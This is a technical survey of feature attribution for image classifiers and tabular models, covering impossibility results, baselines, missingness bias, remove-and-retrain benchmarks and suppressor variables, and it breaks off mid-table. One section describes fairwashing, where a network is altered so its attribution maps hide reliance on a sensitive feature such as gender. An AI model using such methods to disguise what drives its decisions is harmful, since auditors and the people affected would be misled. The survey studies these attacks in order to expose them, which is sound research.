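People often use a map based on a distant baseline to answer questions about small changes, such as whether a slightly darker watermark would change the diagnosis from an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible networks this can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value.

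The theorem concerns how the score behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its value in the photograph. It assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside that range, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible networks includes ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second assumption.

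A one-feature example shows why the result holds. Suppose a patch has brightness 0.5 and the baseline is black, with brightness 0. As the brightness goes from 0.4 to 0.6, network A's score rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and network B's falls from 1.1 to 0.9. Both score 1 at 0.5, and below 0.4 both scores fall linearly to 0 at black. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the total change from the baseline, which is 1 for both networks. A user who sees only this attribution can't tell whether brightening the patch raises or lowers the score. Choosing a different score at black can give either network any attribution, including zero.

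With more features, the proof uses networks that depend only on the feature in question, and linearity and completeness together reduce the problem to this case. The theorem then applies to any rule for deciding from the attribution whether a network has a certain behaviour. The rule's guaranteed rate of correct detections over all networks with the behaviour can't exceed its worst rate of false alarms over networks with the contrasting behaviour, so its guarantee is no better than a coin flip's.

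This may be a worst case, and trained networks may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they show that under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. They also trained convolutional networks on three sets of small images, ten networks per set. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps predicted the direction of the effect and which pixels had large effects.

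Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing on the images, but so were the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tables of data, the last three sometimes did much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on such tables are simpler. The image result is also limited to single pixels, so it is weak evidence of how well the maps would do for whole regions or for aspects such as texture. Single pixels have very little effect, and when the researchers tried smaller changes, the output sometimes didn't change at all at the computer's precision.

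Several things escape the theorem. In a linear model, standard methods reveal the local behaviour exactly. The gradient gives the right answer for any change that is small enough for the network in question. Single removal isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though it doesn't measure small changes either. And a researcher can always run the network on nearby images. If the score can't change faster than a known rate, any sizeable effect extends over a range of values, and random trials will eventually find it. With n trials the chance of detecting a change of ε is at least

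1 − (1 − 2ε/(Kδ))ⁿ,

where K is the maximum rate, and this test raises no false alarms. For one pixel with K = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92% chance. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a ten-pixel watermark.

The theorem doesn't make integrated gradients or Shapley values wrong as measures of reliance. They divide the total change in output from the baseline among the input features, and in the example that change is 1 for both networks. The error is to assume that this division also describes the effects of small changes to the input.

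### When a local explanation is informative

The gradient has the opposite limitation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation of one decision narrows down what the rest of the function could be. They start with a class of functions that might include the network and select those that give the photograph the same score as the network does. From these, they select the ones that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second selection is strictly less complex than the first.

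Their measure of complexity is the Rademacher complexity, which is higher the better a set F of functions can fit random labels:

R_n(F) = E [max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i)].

The x_i are n random inputs, and each label σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An explanation that rules out a few functions isn't informative if the remaining functions can fit random labels just as well. An "explanation" that only repeats the score doesn't rule out any functions.

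The gradient is never informative over all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. A function that gives the right score at the photograph and fits the random labels as well as possible can be changed in a tiny area around the photograph so that it has the required gradient there. This area can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the fit does not change.

This is compatible with the gradient's success on sufficiently small changes, because those changes may have to be arbitrarily small when the class has no limit on curvature. Limiting the steepness alone doesn't help, since the slope can still change abruptly. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient becomes informative if both the steepness and the curvature have known limits. If the score has slope s in some direction and its curvature is at most M, any step shorter than 2s/M in that direction must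 raise the score. At a saturated photograph, s is zero, so this bound doesn't guarantee a rise for a step of any size.

A ReLU network violates the curvature condition at its folds. An alternative is to supply the gradient with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the photograph. Given a limit on steepness, this also makes the gradient informative, but someone has to establish the guarantee for the particular network.

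Methods that make large changes aren't necessarily better. Günther and colleagues studied SHAP on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth, given enough random inputs, but not for trees of unlimited depth. SHAP depends only on the tree's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the original. A deep enough tree can fit random labels on all other inputs without changing either.

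These results depend on how much one already knows about the network, and they class an explanation only as informative or not. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how much information an explanation contains, or how low the curvature must be for a gradient to be useful in practice. They also cite earlier work that built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a network can be simple in this sense without being trivial. They conclude that current explanations are unfit for auditing without extra guarantees. This is reasonable when the auditor knows nothing about the network, but less clear when the auditor can test its behaviour repeatedly.

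Some explanations are informative even for very large classes of functions. One is a perfect anchor, a rule that defines a region around the input where the label stays the same. Another is the nearest input with a different label, which guarantees that every closer input has the original label. Both describe part of the class pre-image, the set of inputs that receive the same label, so they cover changes of a definite size. Practical algorithms find a nearby input with a different label but don't prove that it is the nearest, so they don't provide this guarantee.

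## Whether responses to unnatural images count

Most of the tests described so far run the network on images that no camera would produce, such as a cat with a flat grey body, a photograph faded halfway to black or a metamer that looks like noise. The gradient at an ordinary photograph is only partly an exception, because it covers every small change, including changes that never occur between photographs. Training corrected the network's outputs only on photographs, and researchers disagree about whether its outputs on other images belong in an account of what it uses.

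### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose that in every photograph the evidence for "cat" from the ears, a, equals the evidence from the fur, b, and that both range from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5. Three networks compute the "cat" score differently:

- S₁ = a
- S₂ = b
- S₃ = a + 1,000(a − b)

The three scores are identical for every photograph, but for an edited image with full ears and no fur they are 1, 0 and 1,001. On the whole-function view, the networks use different things because they respond differently to some possible image. On the natural-image view, the edited image is irrelevant to how the networks classify photographs, because only responses to natural images matter for ordinary decisions.

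*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes this choice for the Shapley value, which needs a score for images with some inputs hidden. The version that is true to the model fills in hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones. For S₁ and a photograph with a = b = 1, it gives the ears 0.5 and the fur 0. The version that is true to the data fills in only values that fit the visible inputs. It gives each 0.25, crediting the fur even though the network never reads it, because the ears can be inferred from the fur. For S₃, the first version gives the ears 500.5 and the fur −500, and the second again gives each 0.25. The paper concludes that the right choice depends on the application.

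Replacing some input features without regard to the others can produce wrong explanations. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tested this on a model that detects outliers in synthetic data. (The data manifold is the thin region that real data occupy among all possible inputs.) The features of a normal example were noisy readings of one hidden quantity, so they roughly agreed. Mixing in values from other examples broke this agreement and created new outliers. A quarter of the explanations were wrong with minimal noise, and two thirds at a noise level of 0.15. This task favors the paper's argument, because the model detects outliers by checking whether the features agree.

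Someone can also exploit the unchecked responses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes work by Slack and colleagues on models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, when given real data. Changing how the models behaved on other inputs caused the Shapley values to give that feature no credit.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that training a network on unnatural inputs would make it a different network. Defenders of the whole-function view can use this point to answer the objection that the original network never trained on such inputs. The paper still opposes using unfamiliar inputs, partly because a model's response to them may reflect its priors. Its example is a language model that learns to classify single words by sentiment and then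 has to respond to a mask symbol it didn't see in that training.

The natural-image view also needs a boundary between natural and unnatural images, and that boundary is not fixed. A photograph of a hairless cat breaks the rule a = b, so S₁ and S₂ give different results for a real animal. X-rays from a new hospital were also outside the COVID-19 classifier's training data, and its failure on them was worth knowing about. Behaviour on unfamiliar images therefore helps predict failures, even if it is a poor guide to the decision on a familiar photograph.

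### Every replacement adds something

Painting over the fur removes it and adds a grey shape. The change in score combines both effects, and the second depends on what replaces the fur.

| Replacement | What it leaves or adds | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark shape with sharp edges | Dark parts count for too little; the shape may suggest another class |
| Average colour | An even patch with edges | Parts close to that colour count for too little |
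| Blur | Large shapes and colours remain | Fine detail counts for more than coarse structure |
| Noise | A texture found in no photograph | The texture may suggest a class |
| Generated content | Something plausible, perhaps more fur | Predictable parts count for too little |

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied the choice of baseline for integrated gradients, using the ImageNet network Inception V4. The method gives zero importance to any pixel that already has the baseline colour, so with a black baseline the black parts of a killer whale get no importance. Choosing another constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. The problem can be starker outside images. For example, a blood sugar level of zero would get no importance with a baseline of zero, even though it would be fatal.

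They compared several alternatives. One replaces each pixel with the most distant possible value, which removes the blind spot but produces something like a photographic negative, which retains much information about the original. Random noise has blind spots wherever it matches the photograph, but averaging over many noise images evens these out. Averaging over other training photographs does the same with realistic pixel values, but the images along the path are then blends of two photographs, so they are still unnatural.

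Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by ranking the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, removing the top-ranked ones and recording the fall in the logit. Baselines of noise and of training photographs did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle. They don't name a best baseline.

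### Missingness bias

When part of an image is replaced, the new pixels can affect a network's prediction more than the loss of the old ones. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original class. Filling the patches with average or random colours had similar effects. Blurring had a smaller effect, but it left some information in the image, since a person could still roughly recognise an object when the whole image was blurred. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks, including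 an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

This can make an attribution map unreliable. LIME fits a weighted sum to the network's scores on partly masked copies of an image. When it was used to rank patches for the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the top patches for two colours overlapped little more than random choices would. When the researchers blacked out LIME's highest-ranked patches, the ResNet's answer changed about as fast as it did with a random ranking or with rankings made for a different network. A deletion test on this ResNet therefore couldn't distinguish an informative map from a worthless one.

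Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a separate list of numbers, so they could leave patches out without putting anything in their place. The transformer's prediction stayed the same far longer as they removed patches, and its own LIME map beat the alternatives. However, the transformer also did much better than the ResNet when they blacked out its patches, so leaving them out explains only part of the advantage. The original transformer hadn't been trained on incomplete images either. An unfamiliar image therefore doesn't necessarily produce a meaningless response, and some networks handle such images better than others.

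The ResNet tends to answer "crossword puzzle" when someone adds black squares, and on the whole-function view this is a fact about what it uses. But this response is to the black squares, so it doesn't show that the network relied on a dog's snout before a square covered it. A simple control is to place the same filler elsewhere in the photograph and compare the effects. The COVID-19 study used a thousand random patch swaps for this purpose, which makes its result on the marker more convincing than a single occlusion would be.

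### Generated replacements

A generative network can fill the hidden region with plausible content. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used an existing network that completes missing regions of photographs. This avoids black squares but changes what the test measures. If someone hides a cat's flank, a good generator will probably paint fur there. The score of a classifier that depends entirely on fur then stays the same, and the test finds no reliance on that region. The same thing happens to S₂ = b when a generator infers the missing fur from the ears.

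Such a test measures how much the score depends on content that the rest of the photograph doesn't predict. It is useful for finding the effect of an unexpected object, but much less useful for deciding whether the network uses fur or ears. Sarpong and Commey add that the method needs a second model, whose validity someone has to check. A generator trained on enough X-rays from one hospital might even put the hospital's marker back into the image. Generating several fillings and reporting the score for each would at least show how much the conclusion depends on which filling is used.

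### Five replacements in flood detection

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested replacements on a convolutional network that marks each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. The data were about 450 images of 512 by 512 pixels, covering eleven floods. In the main comparison, they replaced one 32 by 32 patch at a time and measured how the probability of water changed across the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A patch got a positive score if replacing it lowered that probability.

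The results depended strongly on the replacement:

- With the darkest value in the image, almost every patch scored positive, and background patches usually scored higher than water. Water looks dark in these images, so this filler resembles water.
- With the average background value, water patches supported the prediction in some groups of scenes and counted against it in others.
- A random constant based on the surroundings, or a patch from another image, gave maps similar to those from the average background value, because most of the data are background.
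- Shuffling the pixels within a patch made the shorelines stand out, since it keeps the brightness values but mixes water with land.

They then removed the highest-scoring regions first, on 44 test images, and measured how well the predicted water still overlapped with the real water, where 1 is a perfect match. The network classified noise as water wherever it appeared, so they instead replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value. For maps made with the darkest value, the average overlap during removal was typically above 0.7, so the regions ranked highest mattered little. For maps made by shuffling, it was near 0.3 in scenes with narrow rivers or scattered water and near 0.7 in scenes with large areas of water. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that even the 0.3 may be a coincidence. Shuffling gives a narrow river a high score by destroying its boundary,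 and the map then does well on the removal test because it marks water.

These maps contradict one another only if each is taken to show what the network uses in general. The shuffling map and the background map could each be correct for its own replacement, one showing that boundaries matter and the other that certain values do. The study covers only one network and two classes, so any filler looks like either water or background and none is neutral. The 44 images fall into five groups of about nine each. The researchers formed these groups partly from scores made with the average background value, so some of the regularity within groups for that replacement comes from the grouping itself. They didn't test blurring or generated content, and the figures may not hold for photographs with a thousand classes.

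### Changing the map without changing the answer

The gradient needs no filler, but two experiments by overlapping teams show how loosely a network's answers constrain it. In the first, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered the photograph and left the network alone. They chose a target map hᵗ and searched for an image x′ that minimised

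‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖S(x′) − S(x)‖².

Here h is the attribution map, S is the network's output and x is the original photograph. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second, weighted by γ, keeps the output the same. After a few thousand steps, changes that a person could hardly see could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat photograph. The experiment covered 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. It used the ImageNet network VGG-16, whose predicted class never changed.

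They attribute the change in the map to the curvature of the surface formed by images with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays constant. In a ReLU network, the surface also has kinks. The noise was designed to change the map, so the experiment shows what an adversary can do rather than how unstable maps are between ordinary photographs.

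Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, altered the network rather than the photographs. They trained a copy of a classifier to match the original's outputs on the training images while producing maps shaped like the number 42. On new images from CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale pictures, the copy's maps closely resembled the 42. Its accuracy differed from the original's by about 0.2 percent, and the mean squared difference between their probabilities was around 0.001. A single altered network could produce misleading maps under the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients methods.

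In S₃, the extra term 1,000(a − b) is zero for every photograph but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1,001, −1,000). Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. If tax is always 40% of income, the bank can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any decision. The gradient is then 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so a decision that depends mostly on gender appears to depend mostly on income and tax.

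They prove a general version. If natural images vary in only d independent directions among D pixel values, there is a network that agrees with the original on all of them and whose gradient map differs from any chosen target by a mean squared error of at most

d / D,

once the entries of both maps are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For a 224 by 224 colour image with d = 1,500, this is about 0.01. Agreement on photographs fixes the gradient only along the d directions in which photographs vary.

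These gradients are still correct derivatives. The altered network is sensitive in the directions that its map marks, just as an ordinary network's output changes under adversarial noise. But a score can be sensitive to a pixel that did not help to decide the class of the photograph. The problem could also affect unaltered networks, since ordinary training leaves the other directions largely unconstrained too. Adding the same function to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged for all images, whereas this alteration changes the output for some unnatural image, so a large enough search could in principle expose it.

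### What a noise-like metamer reveals

A metamer that looks like noise but produces the same response as a cat photograph raises the same dispute. For S₁ = a, an image with ears and no fur gets the same score as one with both, and the score stays constant as the fur gradually disappears. The unnatural image shows that the score doesn't depend on fur. No natural image in this example could show this, because fur and ears always appear together in photographs.

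Suppose another network computes S = a + c, where c measures a faint pattern that occurs in no photograph. An image with a = 0 and c = 1 has the same score as a cat with full ears. This metamer shows only that the pattern can substitute for ears. The network still responds to ears, because removing them from any photograph lowers its score by the full value of a.

Noise-like metamers of ordinary networks probably involve a lot of substitution, since these networks react to nearly invisible patterns. But adversarially trained networks react less to such patterns, and people still find their late-stage metamers harder to recognise than photographs, so these patterns may not be the whole explanation.

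If the network's response stays the same while a photograph changes gradually and realistically, for example as fur turns into plastic, both views can accept that the network ignores that change. The response to a noise image can't support such a specific conclusion, but it still matters wherever an attacker can choose the input.

### Remedies and their costs

One way to make reconstructions more realistic is to restrict the search to images that are likely under a natural-image prior. This makes a positive result more persuasive, because a realistic cat without fur that produces the original response is hard to dismiss as an oddity. Failing to find such an image is weaker evidence, since the prior may have excluded the relevant images. For example, a prior trained on photographs of furry cats might exclude hairless ones.

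For gradients, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part that lies along the data manifold. They estimate the manifold's directions either from a photograph's nearest neighbours in the training set or with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. After this projection, the original and altered networks had similar maps, and deliberate attacks on the maps were much less successful. The autoencoder version took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small images of CIFAR-10, and they expect ImageNet to be computationally demanding and difficult. Projection also loses information. In the example with a = b, the projected gradient is (½, ½) for S₁, S₂ and S₃, so it can't show whether a network uses the ears or the fur.

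Dombrowski and colleagues instead reduce the curvature by replacing each ReLU with a smooth version, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), when computing the map, where z is the ReLU's input. A smaller β gives a gentler bend, and a value around 1 largely restored the original maps. This takes one forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies for a similar effect. As with SmoothGrad, the result describes a smoothed network, not the deployed one.

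Training a network on masked images makes the images used in removal tests less unfamiliar to it. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs with a random half of the patches blacked out. Missingness bias fell sharply, and deletion tests could now distinguish the network's own LIME map from a random one. But the new network may reach its answers differently. If the old one needed fur to recognise cats, the new one was trained to recognise them with their fur hidden, and may rely more on ears even in intact photographs. ROAR, a well-known benchmark that retrains after removal, also tests a substitute network. This objection doesn't apply if the network trained with masks is the one people deploy, although its training prepares it only for the kind of mask it has seen.

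## What the trained network relies on against what the data offer

Suppose every cat photograph in a training set shows both ears and fur, and either is enough to recognise a cat. A network trained on these photographs may still depend on the ears alone, in which case covering the ears in the test photographs ruins its accuracy. But a new network trained and tested on photographs with the ears covered is just as accurate as the original was, because it learns to use the fur. The first result shows what the original network relies on, and the second shows what a network could learn from the remaining pixels.

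### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to compare attribution methods without running a network on unfamiliar images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the collapse therefore came from the strangeness of the images, not from missing information. ROAR works as follows:

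1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.
5. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

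A map is rated better when accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets and added a second control, the Sobel filter, which marks edges without a network. The table shows the accuracy in percent with 90% of pixels removed, for ImageNet and for Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 |
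| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, leaving 65.02% accuracy on Birdsnap. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

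The three basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, which put a pixel with a large negative gradient last even though the score is very sensitive to it. Squaring the values first, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, made these methods slightly better than random. The original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues also ignore signs, so the worse-than-random result doesn't directly apply to them. Squaring alone doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than the other methods.

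### Why the score describes the data

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR doesn't test the original network. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. If they were redundant, Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall sharply once the last redundant pixels are removed.

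But such a fall doesn't show which of the redundant cues the original network used. For the network that depends on ears, a correct map marks the ears and a wrong one marks the fur. Whichever is removed, the new network can learn from the other, so both maps get the same poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset than a measure of a particular model. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed the top 70% of pixels according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, and retrained networks lost no accuracy. The other 30% evidently contained enough information to learn the classes, but the original network may still have depended on the removed pixels.

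A drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two pixels, where the first equals the class and the second is random. An attribution method might mark the first pixel for some networks and the second for others. When it marks the second, the class can still be read from the first after removal. A map that always marks the first pixel would therefore get the best possible ROAR score, even though it contains no information about any network.

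They found a similar effect on real photographs by blurring attribution maps. Blurring a map without consulting the network can't add information about the network, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some improvements were small, probably because it makes the removed pixels form compact areas. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy when a random 90% of pixels was removed, but 5.3% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

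Hooker and colleagues compared SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, with removing scattered random pixels. That control is easy for a compact mask to beat, which makes the two methods' success harder to interpret. Compactness probably isn't the whole explanation, though. With 10% of pixels removed, accuracy on Birdsnap was 41.7% for VarGrad and 60.1% for random pixels. The gap was smaller on CUB-200, where accuracy was 65.9% for a random rectangle and 75.6% for random pixels, although the datasets differ.

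Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels and retraining. On ImageNet, new networks reached 63.25% accuracy with the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest and 63.60% with a random 10%. The pixels whose removal had lowered accuracy so much were no better to learn from than random ones. Random pixels are scattered and give a rough sketch of the whole photograph, whereas a compact patch shows one part of it in detail.

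### Masks that reveal the class

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of missing pixels give it additional cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task in which the class is the side of the image, left or right, that contains an object. A good map marks the object, so the filled-in area appears on the same side. The new network can infer the class from the filler's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

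They separate the effect of the mask from that of the pixels with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. I(x′; C) is the mutual information between x′ and C, a measure of how much one tells about the other, and a vertical bar means "given". Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information that the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the filler is a constant colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is close to zero and does little to offset the second.

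Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values, to find out how much a mask reveals about the class. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, so ROAR's comparison with random removal puts every real attribution method at a disadvantage. This may be another reason the basic methods did worse than random.

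They propose a filler that is harder to recognise. They replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four that share a side and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. When two neighbouring pixels are both missing, each one's value depends on the other's, so they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little random noise to hide the regularity of the averages.

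Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with the new filler, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings when the filler was a constant colour (rank correlation −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with the new filler. Retraining also made much less difference to the rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. The researchers therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias", which takes less than 1% of the time needed with retraining.

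ROAD returns to testing the original network, so it measures reliance. But its filler is computed from the surrounding pixels, which preserves smooth areas, as blurring does, and so removes less than a constant colour would. The agreement between rankings also doesn't show that the original and retrained networks depend on the same pixels. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map also improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Kim and colleagues report that their coarse-to-fine version of integrated gradients had the best overall ROAD score on three ImageNet classifiers, but the method aims to produce less speckled maps, so some of that lead could come from smoothness.

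### Suppressor variables

Even when both the network and the data are fully known, people can disagree about what the network uses. Suppose photographs show an object in front of a white wall, and the task is to tell whether the object's paint is pale (y = 1) or dark (y = −1). The lighting n varies independently of the paint. If brightness is measured from its average, the object and the wall have

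x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n.

The network f = x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly by subtracting the lighting. The wall's brightness alone is useless for this task because it has no relation to the object's paint. A suppressor is a variable like x₂ that doesn't predict the class but helps remove noise from a variable that does. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could all be suppressors in image classification.

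The gradient of f is (1, −1), so the output is as sensitive to the wall as to the object. The wall also matters under ablation. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, replacing the wall with its average brightness lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%. Retraining doesn't recover the lost accuracy, because a new network that sees only the object also gets 69%. A network that sees only the wall gets 50%. In these data, the wall therefore helps classification only when combined with the object.

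Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the results of many methods for a more general version of this problem, in which correlated noise affects two features but only one depends on the class. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and two removal tests all gave the other feature, the suppressor, a nonzero importance. The suppressor's weight in the best linear classifier can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The few methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero importance all use statistics of the data. One takes the covariance between each feature and the network's output, which in the painted-object example is 1 for the object and 0 for the wall.

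Haufe and colleagues argue that crediting x₂ is misleading because people take importance as a sign that a feature is related to the class. They propose the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature and the class are statistically dependent. Their example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age. A researcher who sees age marked as important might then wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease. A doctor might reject a good classifier because its map marks tissue unrelated to the diagnosis.

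They add that the network alone doesn't show whether f = x₁ − x₂ removes noise from one input or combines evidence from both. The same function would combine evidence if x₁ and x₂ were independent and each related to the class.

The natural reply is that the network does depend on x₂. If someone edits a photograph of a pale object to brighten the wall by 3, the output falls from 1 to −2 and the answer becomes "dark". Anyone who wants to know whether the classifier will work in a room with grey walls needs this information, and a method that gives the wall zero importance hides it.

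Haufe and colleagues say that changing x₂ in an equivalent example wouldn't affect the output at all. That is true if the lighting changes, because the object and the wall then brighten together, but false if only the wall's pixels change. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* avoids this confusion by distinguishing the real features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The suppressor argument shows that an input can be important without being related to the class, but the gradient and ablation results still correctly describe how f responds to its inputs.

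Suppressors also cast doubt on a test that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a flaw in testing without retraining. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone. But their formula adds a strong shared noise to all 16 features, so the best linear model generally uses the 12 to cancel noise in the other four. Removing them therefore harms that model, while a retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. The drop without retraining correctly showed that the trained model relied on the 12 features, and the ROAR result showed that the data allow accurate classification without them.

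### Two kinds of Shapley value

Shapley values also depend on this choice. Interventional Shapley values are true to the model, while conditional Shapley values are true to the data and fill in hidden inputs to fit the visible ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of scoring a partly hidden input agree only when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends the interventional version with a causal argument. The numbers fed into a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. To find the effect of setting one input, a researcher should therefore leave the others at their usual distribution. The conditional version lets the other inputs change with the one being set, which mixes in their effects. The paper also reports experiments on linear models in which the interventional values were much more accurate,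 but it defined the correct answer as each coefficient times the input's distance from its average. That is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the conditional version was almost certain to score worse.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses two experiments to illustrate why the choice between interventional and conditional rankings should depend on the purpose. In the first, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default, and the researchers set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much more with interventional rankings, because conditional rankings credited features that don't affect the model's output. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to select a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional rankings recovered more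 of the 40, because they also credited genes that the model had left out.

The same property can help detect hidden bias. The researchers trained a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. A sensitive feature that a developer deliberately excluded could receive credit in the same way.

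*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which fills in the hidden inputs according to what would happen if someone changed the visible ones in the real world. If two features are correlated because of a common cause, the result is the same as the interventional one. For example, ears and fur appear together because both belong to a cat, but removing the fur wouldn't remove the ears.

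Conditional Shapley values don't satisfy Haufe and colleagues' criterion either. For a pale object in dim light, y = 1 and n = −1, so x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. The table gives the score of f = x₁ − x₂ for each set of visible inputs.

| Visible | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
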